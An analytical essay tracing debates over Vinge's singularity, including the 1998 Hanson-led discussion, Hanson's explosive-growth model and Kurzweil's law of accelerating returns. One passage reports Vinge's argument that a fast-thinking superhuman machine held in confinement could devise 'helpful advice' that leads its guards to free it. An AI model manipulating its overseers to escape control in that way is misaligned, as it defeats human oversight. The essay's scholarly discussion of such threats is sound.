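Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Without fixed dates, a forecast of "within thirty years" can be renewed indefinitely.

The "event" is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, not the transformation that follows. In the paper's abstract, Vinge predicts more loosely that within thirty years people will have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence, which could be true even if nobody had yet done so. He did not say how surprised he would be, so the range has no probability attached. In 2003 he commented that the range still seemed reasonable to him, and he repeated it in notes for a talk in July 2010 (Vinge 2010).

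Vinge was less strict about timing in a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Kelly (2010) reproduces in *Singular Visionary*. He said that if his ideas were true, the singularity would happen within fifty years, or as late as 2045.

The window leaves little time to develop the software. At the 1992 workshop on machine intelligence, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge expected many false starts in the software and thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware parity came late in Moravec's range, such a machine would arrive after the window. Vinge's date therefore depended on either fairly quick progress in hardware or success through intelligence amplification.

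### The comparison with animals

Vinge asked what would happen a month or two after the first superhuman mind appeared, and answered that he had "only analogies". His main one was the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom. In an earlier version, which LessWrong also quotes, he wrote that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television, but a dog never could. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death, his example was a goldfish that could not understand what the two men were doing as they talked.

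The goldfish example is about understanding as well as prediction. The fish could watch the whole interview and still not understand it. If people stood in the same relation to superhuman minds, they could live in the new world and have it patiently explained to them, yet never understand parts of it unless their own minds changed. The comparison, if sound, would establish the strong claim that some of the future is inconceivable.

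The comparison with dogs would not show that the whole future is inconceivable. A dog cannot grasp what a mortgage is, but it knows when its owner usually feeds it and which neighbours to avoid. Similarly, people might learn a good deal about how superhuman minds treated them without understanding why. The comparison also gives no evidence about when such minds will appear. In a 1998 debate over Vinge's claim, one question was whether people, who have language and science, could ever be as limited as a dog.

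The comparison also works only for a certain kind of superhuman mind. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He used the weak kind to explain why people could not safely lock up a superhuman machine. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards can do ten years of thinking in about five minutes of their time. Vinge argued that, with years to think, such a prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would lead to an escape.

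Such a mind would be dangerous, but people could follow its reasoning if they had a record of it and enough time to read. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight. By that reasoning, speed does not explain the gap between dogs and people, so the analogy with animals requires strong superhumanity.

Vinge tried to describe strong superhumanity, though he admitted that it was hard to do precisely. He expected such minds to exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate and unchanging minds. These guesses are fairly specific, and if they have any value, people can foresee something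 even about strongly superhuman minds.

### Characters more intelligent than their author

Vinge also drew support for his argument from writing fiction. LessWrong gives Yudkowsky's rephrasing of the rule, which is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be equally intelligent to know what such a character would think. Vinge concluded from Campbell's letter that he should keep such characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

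Authors can cheat a little by planting a useful object in an early chapter, choosing only puzzles whose answers they know, or deciding that a plausible plan succeeds. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These tricks make a character seem quick or lucky, which is roughly weak superhumanity, but they do little to help an author show a better kind of thought.

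If the rule is sound, people cannot work out in advance the particular choices of a mind much more intelligent than their own, but they may still be able to predict the results. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its every move, but they knew it would try to win.

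People can be ignorant about every step and still be confident about the outcome. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. The observer would give the same probabilities for a program that picks among the 20 moves at random. The forecast for the game would be very different, because a good player should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat the random program.

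The chess example depends on a known goal, because the rules define a win. If nobody knew what a superhuman mind was trying to achieve, its intelligence would be much less useful for predicting the outcome. People could still list possible goals and consider what the world would be like under each. The writer's difficulty therefore supports the claim that the future is unpredictable, but not the stronger claim that it is inconceivable, for which Vinge's only support was the analogy with animals.

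### If the singularity does not happen

Vinge acknowledged in 1993 that the singularity might never come. In that case, he expected growth in hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". They would probably see the period as a golden age, though it would also be an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. Vinge also listed signs that would suggest the singularity was coming, such as the automation of increasingly high-level jobs.

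In his 2003 comments, Vinge wrote that this passage had missed the strongest argument against the singularity. People might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organize it into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Vinge's counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware:

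S = c log H

Here S is the effectiveness of the software, H is the effectiveness of the hardware, and c is a constant. Each doubling of H adds the same amount to S. With logarithms to base 10, increasing H from a thousand to a million raises log H from 3 to 6, so this thousandfold improvement in hardware only doubles the effectiveness of the software. Exponential progress in hardware would then produce only linear progress in software.

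In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) described how the singularity might fail to happen. In his scenario, large software projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Demand for faster chips falls because nobody can make good use of them, and manufacturers slow their plans. Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight, and research on materials stagnates, partly for lack of better computers. Vinge called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". He pictured ageing enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around old people's homes, asking where the singularity was.

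He also sketched three longer-term futures without a singularity. The world might return to a nuclear standoff and perhaps destroy itself. It might enter a golden age with a smaller and richer population. Or civilization might repeatedly collapse and recover, which Vinge thought much more plausible than the golden age. He recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth to improve humanity's chances.

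Vinge outlined tens of thousands of years of a future without superhuman minds, but had only analogies for the month after their arrival. He considered even the ordinary future unpredictable, and repeatedly said "Who knows?" in the talk, but he could name its possibilities and compare them. He thought people could not do this for life after a singularity.

The early warning Vinge described in 1993 did not appear on schedule. In his 2010 talk, he noted that computers had reached petaflop speeds (a thousand trillion calculations a second) and that hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's projection.

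### How Vinge restated the claim

In an April 2005 talk to USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Vinge (2005) warned against trusting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He presented the singularity as one of four scenarios, alongside a collapse of computing, a future stuck with old software, and a state that uses computers to enforce the law everywhere. The warning is in tension with his window of 2005 to 2030, which he had based largely on the trend in hardware.

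In the same talk, he described what follows a singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier technological advances. This is a much weaker claim than "completely unknowable", the phrase in the 1995 interview, because something can be harder to foresee than the effects of the printing press and still be partly foreseeable. He still had little faith in attempts to look beyond the singularity, and compared them to a tadpole speculating about how to manage wetlands.

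In September 2005, at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) confirmed that a singularity does not require anything to become infinite. He said the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely future that did not begin with a catastrophe.

Vinge later used stronger wording. In the 2007 talk, he said that events after the singularity were "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". In the interview with Orban a year later, he said he held more firmly than most people to the view that the singularity is an event horizon nobody can see past.

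Vinge also conceded in that interview that if people became more intelligent during the transition, its unintelligibility might be "a moot point". Moravec had made a similar objection when the two met in 1982. He agreed with Vinge's argument but not with the word "singularity", because someone who took part in the change would experience it as smooth. Vinge remembered him saying, "I intend to ride that curve."

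Moravec's objection answers only part of the claim. A person whose mind improved step by step might understand each stage on reaching it, but might not have been able to imagine or describe the later stages in 1982, just as a three-year-old who will grow up to understand algebra cannot yet explain it.

The concession also depends on speed, because people can keep up only if they have time to change. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which would take years or decades, from a hard takeoff, which might take only about a hundred hours. Most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought a hard takeoff very unlikely. Vinge found it frightening but not implausible. He again used animals as a comparison, saying that even Stone Age hunters must have seemed unnaturally quick to adapt to the animals around them. He also mentioned Slammer, a computer worm that by his recollection had reached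 nearly all its accessible targets worldwide in about 20 minutes. Slammer is evidence of how fast a finished program can spread across existing machines, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast a mind could redesign itself.

By 2010 Vinge thought people might know more about the approach to the singularity than they had in 1993. He said they knew no more about the world after it, because the most intelligent participants would still be beyond human understanding. He had previously preferred to compare the singularity to the rise of humankind, but now thought the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a closer match. He expected as much variety and change within decades as the Cambrian had produced over millions of years.

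The new comparison suits a future with many kinds of mind, but it gives less support to the claim that the future cannot be known. When humans arose, other animals already had minds that could fail to understand them. Before the Cambrian explosion, probably no creature could expect anything about the future, so the explosion provides little evidence about what a thinking observer could have foreseen.

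## 1998: the debate over whether a fast-changing future must be unpredictable

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson set out to test Vinge's claim. He thought conversations about the singularity wandered across so many topics that nobody examined any of them closely. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Good, Moravec and Stent were among those invited who did not comment. Anyone could then join a discussion from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians email list, a forum for technological optimists. *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) reprints eight of the comments.

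Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine equal to a person. He noticed that this group objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Several of the critics also expected such minds to arise, so they could concentrate on what anyone could foresee about the world afterwards.

### Bostrom's three claims

Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims behind the word "singularity" and named them Verticality (very fast change), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He took Unpredictability to mean that people can predict nothing beyond a certain point, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three claims. Bostrom doubted that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two did.

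Unpredictability is a very strong claim, he pointed out, because it means that people can know nothing about the later world. A single sound prediction would refute it. In an earlier email, *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had noted an odd consequence of defining the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. On that definition, the same events could be a singularity for one person but not for another who had found a way to make one meaningful prediction, even if they looked like a singularity in every other respect.

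Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable. He thought that values might allow much more detailed forecasts, because people would create the superintelligences, or become them, and so could influence what they wanted. A superintelligence with very advanced technology could then make the world fit its wishes. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people will probably hold when the first superintelligence appears, and work out which world would best satisfy each. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis", because once events were on a track towards one of these worlds, they would continue to its end.

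Bostrom's forecast about space is less secure than it looks, because although physics sets the top speed, expansion also requires a mind that has some use for distant matter. He offered the forecast against Vinge's suggestion that people see no signs of alien civilizations because they are too strange to interact with. Vinge partly conceded the point in his reply to another commenter, the novelist David Brin, where he wrote that self-destruction would explain the absence of signs better than the singularity does.

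The track hypothesis relies on the same reasoning as the Deep Blue example, that a known goal and great ability together make the result fairly predictable. Its weak point is the list of goals. Bostrom allowed that builders might create a mind with values they had not intended, but he thought this would take a serious mistake. He imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, and found it implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build it. If mistakes of this kind are likely, the values of influential people are a poor guide and the list of possible worlds becomes enormously long. Even then, the future would be hard to predict rather than impossible to imagine, since a universe of park benches is easy to picture.

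Bostrom accepted two limits on such forecasts. It might be hard to calculate which arrangement of matter best satisfies a given value, such as pleasure, and people might be unable to imagine what life in that world would feel like. He granted that in this sense posthumans, the superhuman successors of people, could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but he thought people could still usefully predict much of what posthumans would do.

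His last, practical argument was that if nobody could anticipate anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good version of it. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* later answered that people can expect profound change, and so treat the matter as urgent, without knowing what the change will be. But people can't choose what to do from urgency alone. For example, a government that prefers delaying AI research to speeding it up has to believe something like "a good outcome has a 60% chance if we wait and a 50% chance if we hurry", which is a prediction about the aftermath.

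Bostrom's argument shows that nobody can consistently hold that nothing can be known about the future and also give advice about preparing for it. Vinge's 1993 paper had the subtitle "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". In his reply to Hanson, Vinge agreed that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about superhuman minds is a matter of life and death. Bostrom's argument does not prove that the future is predictable, since we might live in a world where trying to steer it is hopeless.

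### Goldfish and general minds

Hanson argued that the comparison with goldfish assumes minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that none can understand another much higher up. He proposed instead that there is a threshold, and that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, and language makes people general. A calculator with fixed functions can never play chess, but any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs if it has enough memory and time.

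Hanson inferred that people can understand much about many possible minds, including minds far more capable than their own. If the best account of those minds needed new concepts, he saw little reason to doubt that people could learn or develop them. Although individuals can handle only so much complexity, groups already manage systems that no single member understands.

The condition about memory and time matters more than Hanson allowed. If a program needs a trillion operations to produce one word, a computer that performs ten thousand operations a second will take about three years per word. It can run the program, but too slowly to be useful. Similarly, people might be able to follow any single step in a superhuman mind's reasoning and still never get to the end.

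Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with a vast amount of unconscious work beneath it. Such a creature would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which people can imagine fairly well. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, thought that companies already worked this way. In an email post included in the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he wrote that a human chief executive makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of earlier work by others.

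Hanson's argument succeeds against the idea that people would never understand the new world. It is weaker against the claim that nobody can conceive of that world beforehand, because understanding an explanation is much easier than thinking of the idea unprompted. An educated Roman with a patient teacher could probably have learned quantum mechanics, but no Roman would have listed it as a possible discovery. Hanson's best evidence against the second claim was that, after only a few years of serious thought, researchers had worked out much of what quantum computers could do before anyone could build a useful one. This shows that people can explore a future technology once somebody has thought of it.

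### Fog or a wall

Hanson thought that our vision of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon. Two months earlier, in an email called *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) had written that prediction gets harder the further ahead we look, whatever the dates. He understood his opponents' singularity claim to be much stronger, because it singled out one date as special.

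Leitl (1998), in the same thread, called it dangerous to assume that anyone can make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because the assumption creates a false impression of control. The danger is real, but it justifies wide margins of error, not giving up on forecasting. Another post in the thread noted that people in 1798 could not predict 1898 either, and that such ordinary failures did not worry Vinge. His horizon meant being unable to imagine the possibilities at all.

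Fast change does bring Hanson's fog closer. A forecaster who can see usefully through twenty years of change at the 1998 pace would see only two years ahead if change became ten times faster. The forecaster would still see some way ahead at every date. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* later listed the prediction horizon as only one of several definitions of the singularity.

### What insects know about people

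Vinge's comparison with animals may support less than he wanted. The programmer Hal Finney asked how well insects predict people. Insects probably have no understanding in the human sense, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that lets a butterfly find flowers and avoid predators. Finney argued that this model works on its own terms, since butterflies avoid people along with other large animals, and some people do try to catch them. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have long done well around people. People might likewise predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that can be stated in human terms, and miss the rest.

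The butterfly is Finney's best example, because butterflies avoided large animals long before there were people, and the same rule worked on people. Lice and cockroaches are weaker evidence, since natural selection adapted them to living with people over many generations, and people would meet the first superhuman mind without that preparation. Insects also fail to predict the human actions that harm them most, such as a farmer spraying a field or ploughing up a meadow. Finney's argument shows that a much simpler creature can predict some human behaviour, but not that it can predict enough to be safe.

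### Limits that hold for any technology

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable. He argued that people can make predictions without certainty, as long as they give different possibilities different probabilities. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, the evidence made it very likely, though not certain, that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that nobody could make useful predictions of this kind about a world run by superintelligent machines.

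This answers the claim that the future is unpredictable, but not the claim that it is inconceivable. Nielsen's other argument gives us some knowledge of even an inconceivable future, because it rules things out. Special relativity implies that any signal faster than light could also carry messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think such signals are impossible. If they are, nobody who sends a message in 2030 to a planet ten light years away will get an answer before 2050, even with machines nobody has thought of yet.

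Physicists can also find new limits without waiting for new physics. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can perfectly copy unknown quantum states, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Nielsen hoped for more limits from complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. His example was Succinct Circuit Value, a problem that no ordinary computer can solve efficiently. He said researchers had proved the same for quantum computers, but this was only widely believed. Only a proved limit is certain to hold for a machine that may be a better mathematician than anyone alive, and Nielsen said that researchers had settled virtually none of the important questions in complexity theory.

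Nielsen conceded that such limits are "arguably not so interesting" and that he was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions. For example, knowing that a government cannot send messages faster than light is little help in predicting how it will treat its citizens.

He also questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over everything people care about. He observed that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that bacteria thrive alongside people because the two mostly do not compete. If machines preferred a niche that people do not use, parts of human life would go on much as before and remain about as predictable as they are now. Vinge found the comparison with bacteria especially interesting and agreed that coexistence was plausible. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star,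 but that second-rate ones might still be stuck on Earth.

### Harder tasks and slow institutions

Hanson also disputed the claim that smarter entities produce still smarter ones ever faster. He argued that people usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer that redesigns its own mind to be 1% smarter and then uses the improved mind to do it again. If every improvement is equally hard, the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows this example, assuming the first improvement takes one year.

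| Difficulty of each improvement | Time for the first 100 | Time for the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 64 years | 24 years |
| 1% harder than the last | 100 years | 100 years |
| 2% harder than the last | 170 years | 454 years |

If the difficulty of each improvement stays the same, infinitely many improvements fit into 101 years. If it rises by 1% each time, the added difficulty cancels out the gain in speed, and intelligence grows at a steady 1% a year. If it rises by 2%, progress keeps slowing down. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the difficulty rises, which nobody had measured for machines that redesign themselves.

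Hanson drew his evidence from how people improve. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers improve more slowly with time. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Most of these cases have only a weak feedback loop, because a worker who gets better at assembling radios does not get much better at learning. His strongest case was chip design. Computers had helped engineers design faster computers for decades, yet the pace of Moore's law had stayed roughly the same because chips were also becoming harder to design.

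Yudkowsky offered the clearest argument on the other side. Suppose machines as capable as human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the fastest version of Good's loop, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson replied that past doubling times had not shrunk in proportion to the number of people working on hardware, and he did not expect the doubling time to halve if the number of hardware researchers doubled next year. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario to illustrate feedback, not to be a plausible forecast, since nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue for ever. Hanson's objection succeeds against this model, but Yudkowsky's larger point was that better thinking could matter more than faster thinking, and hardware statistics provide little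 evidence about that.

Finney suggested that computers had not yet sped up progress because they still did so little of the world's thinking. Hanson answered that even if they came to do most of it, and their power kept growing at its then-current rate, the economy might double every two years, perhaps too slowly for Vinge's scenario. But even this sceptical estimate implies 32-fold growth in a decade, which could mean faster change than at any time in history.

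Alexander Chislenko doubted that computer memory and speed were the right things to measure. People had charted population until its growth slowed, he wrote, then energy use, then expansion into space, and had now moved on to computers. He suspected that people always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. Vinge agreed that this happens, but thought there was a separate reason to watch hardware, because powerful computers, unlike rockets, plausibly lead to superhuman minds.

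The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that superintelligence would follow at once. Human-level minds already exist, he pointed out, and cognitive scientists have not used theirs to make people much smarter. A very fast mind would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Even a superintelligence would need money and would have to work with people and companies that move at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work.

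Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called More's doubt about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence the best objection in the debate. He argued that a machine with every human mental ability would also keep a computer's speed and precision, like a Kasparov who could pause for a fraction of a second while Deep Blue's circuits checked a million moves. Such a machine would be far better than any person at programming, including rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky expected progress to stall before the human level, while the machine could not yet understand its own design, and then to rise sharply past that level. He granted that More could be right, but thought a machine stuck at the human level would get past it within ten years.

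Yudkowsky's answer weakens More's comparison with cognitive scientists, who can't rewrite their own brains. It does not address the point that experiments and institutions limit how quickly a new idea changes ordinary life, however quickly a machine produces it. Finney foresaw a "social shear", in which ideas would come out of the laboratory much faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could use. If More and Hanson are right about the delay, people would have some warning, because they could forecast from what laboratories had already produced.

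### What was left of Vinge's claim

During the exchange, Vinge reduced his position to two points. He said that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He called this mild version "still very credible" and defended the strong version only as an intuition.

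He also kept making forecasts about the world he had called unknowable. In a post of 16 September he ranked a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer networks first among the possibilities. He ranked second the possibility of no singularity at all, because people fail to manage complex software. In his reply to More he named a sign to watch for. If the builders of very large systems turned from strict software engineering to less predictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Large neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing out rule by rule, fit that description fairly well. They began to win major image-recognition contests in the early 2010s, close to his schedule.

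Sandberg had complained that many discussions stop at the claim that nobody can predict anything after the singularity, much as religious believers stop at the will of God. Hanson quoted this complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who criticized others for trying to make predictions. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation.

Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" to the two points but was not satisfied. Vinge now seemed to him to mean only that big changes will come when superhuman minds arrive, and would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. Yudkowsky thought Vinge's view was correct but too abstract to debate without a specific model, according to a quotation in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Hanson, 1998). Since Vinge was busy, Yudkowsky (1998) offered his own analysis instead in another email of the same title. Hanson asked why, if so many people agreed, he could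 find no published and coherent case for explosive growth. He later clarified that he had not ruled out the singularity, but had said that its supporters had neither defined it nor argued for it coherently.

The complaint is fair. The mild claim is probably true, but it sets no date and allows every kind of forecast that Bostrom, Nielsen and Finney proposed. It could also apply to electricity, which was surely harder for a medieval farmer to understand than a better plough. Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether he accepted that the world in a million or a billion years would be just as unknowable to people now. If Hanson did, Yudkowsky argued, they disagreed only about speed.

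### Hanson's model of explosive growth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had already asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole world economy grow as quickly as computing power. He used "capital" to mean anything that helps make what people want, including skills. Some capital makes goods to consume and the rest makes more capital, so the growth rate depends on how much people invest and how well the investments pay.

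The model uses these quantities:

- p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year.
- n is population growth, then 1.4% a year, and g is growth in consumption per head, then 2%.
- s is the fraction of capital that people use to make more capital.
- A is the total return on the worst project that anyone funds, and i is the share of it that the investor keeps. The rest goes to others, for instance to firms that copy an invention.
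- r is the market rate of return.

With a standard assumption about how people weigh risk, three equations connect them:

r = p + g

r = iA

g + n = sA

The first gives the return that savers demand. People who expect to be richer next year value extra money less then than now, so they ask for more before they postpone spending. The second gives what projects pay to investors, and the third says that total growth equals the invested fraction times its return. Setting the two expressions for r equal gives iA = p + g. Replacing g with sA − n and solving for A gives A = (p − n)/(i − s), so

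total growth = s(p − n)/(i − s)

The paper labels the result as growth per head, but its 1995 figures match only total growth. Hanson somewhat arbitrarily set i at 50%. The first row below is his estimate for 1995, and the other rows are calculated from the formula.

| Fraction invested (s) | Return on the worst project (A) | Market return (r) | Total growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 5% | 3.4% |
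| 40% | 16% | 8% | 6.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 14.4% |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 78% |

Growth becomes infinite as s approaches i. But s gets close to i only if even the worst project that anyone funds pays extremely well, and a technology that makes a few industries hugely profitable is not enough. Companies race to be first into a profitable field, and Hanson argued that the race uses up most of the extra return. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. Even if electricity cost almost nothing to generate, consumers would save little at first, because most of the price covers delivery. He concluded that no single technology was likely to produce explosive growth quickly, although all new technologies together might do so by about 2150.

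The evidence for the 2155 date is weak. Hanson calculated s as a share of i from growth rates in four years between 1750 and 1995, and the figures for 1750 cover only two countries. The share rose from 50% in 1905 to 68% in 1995, or 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 100% in 2155. Nobody observed the share directly, and the model does not require it to keep rising.

Hanson soon became more open to a sudden change. *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000) presented long-run growth as a series of exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry) and predicted something like a singularity within a century. Econlib (2008) quotes a later version, in which growth speeds up 60 to 250 times and the economy doubles in a week to a month instead of about 15 years. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. Finney (2004) asked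 how this fitted with the 1998 conclusion that the world economy absorbs even very broad technologies slowly. One possible answer is that machines able to do nearly all human work would meet the 1998 paper's hardest condition, because labour is an input to almost every project. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) still list bottlenecks among nine counterarguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation*.

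Under the first equation, investors who expected consumption per head to rise by 30% a year would demand a return of about 33% before postponing any spending. A widespread belief in imminent explosive growth should therefore raise market interest rates. Economists in the 2020s used this test to see whether investors expected such growth from AI, though investors can be wrong.

The model also gives reason to doubt that growth could be both extremely fast and completely unpredictable. Its economy grows fast only if people put nearly half of all capital into new projects, which they do because they expect a return. Uncertainty may lead some people to save more, but choosing which projects to fund still requires forecasts. Investors can expect a profit without knowing how the products will change daily life, so a boom could surprise them in many ways, but it could not be completely unpredictable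 to them. A government or a machine with its own resources would not need to persuade outside investors, but it would still need some idea of which projects would work.

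## 1999 to 2005: Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Hanson complained in 1998 that he could find no coherent published case for explosive growth. Kurzweil began to publish one the next year in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and developed it in a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He offered data, equations and dates. Unlike Vinge, he thought he could describe life after the singularity. The 2005 book defines the singularity as a time of change fast and deep enough to transform human life irreversibly, though growth rates stay finite.

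### What the law states

The law of accelerating returns is a claim about evolution in general, with technology as its latest form. In *What's Your Law?*, a short version for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2004) wrote that each epoch of evolution has moved faster by building on the products of the one before. DNA, for example, kept a record of designs that worked, so later evolution did not have to start again. Engineers drew the first computers on paper, but now use existing computers to design new ones. The 1999 book makes the law broader still, with a passage in *Law of Accelerating Returns*, an online collection of extracts, stating that the law predicts the emergence of technology itself.

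Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve, and that when one approaches its limit, another takes over. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil (2020), in *Celebrating*, a set of essays for the anniversary of the 2005 book, describes how transistors replaced vacuum tubes. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still hold a vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limit too, with Moore's law ending by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. Three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would then replace them.

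Four successful shifts from one technology to the next do not guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil argues that as a technology matures, research money flows towards a successor. This makes a successor more likely, but money cannot create one that physics does not allow. For example, jet engines replaced propellers on airliners, but most airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

The last part of the law is that the growth rate itself rises. As a technology becomes cheaper, people spend more on improving it, so it improves faster. Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 twentieth-century machines. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

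Kurzweil made a similar claim about progress as a whole. He thought its rate was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The total is about 20,000 if every year in a decade is counted at the rate reached at the decade's end, but closer to 15,000 if the rate rises smoothly. This difference matters little compared with the difficulty of defining a "year of progress".

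### The equations

The model has two main quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows at a constant percentage rate, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting stock. Computing power grows at the same rate, which is an ordinary Moore's law.

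To make the growth rate rise, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially. The gain in knowledge now depends on spending as well as on computing power per dollar:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

where W₀ is now just a constant. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

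The derivation in the 2001 essay contains two mistakes. It adds up knowledge from time zero with no starting stock, so under its equations knowledge stays at zero. Its final formula has the form (a^(bt))^(ct), which equals a^(bct²) because the exponents multiply. The growth rate of that expression rises linearly rather than exponentially, so it is not a double exponential. The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, corrects both mistakes, and the solution above is the corrected one.

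The corrected algebra holds, but it explains less than it seems to. The second exponential is there because Kurzweil assumed that spending grows exponentially. The model also disagrees with his own figures, as the curve he fitted to his 49 machines makes clear. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

Kurzweil's formula gives 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. The growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 each century, or 1.2% a year. In the model, the growth rate is c₁c₂N, which is proportional to spending. Spending should therefore also have risen by 1.2% a year, only doubling between 1945 and 2000. But by Kurzweil's own account, computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with revenue of more than a trillion dollars.

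Extra money must therefore have bought far less extra progress than the equations assume. Hanson's suggestion that people make the easiest improvements first would explain the difference. The growth rate can still rise, but only if budgets grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty, and Kurzweil's law includes only the budgets.

### Wall or surge

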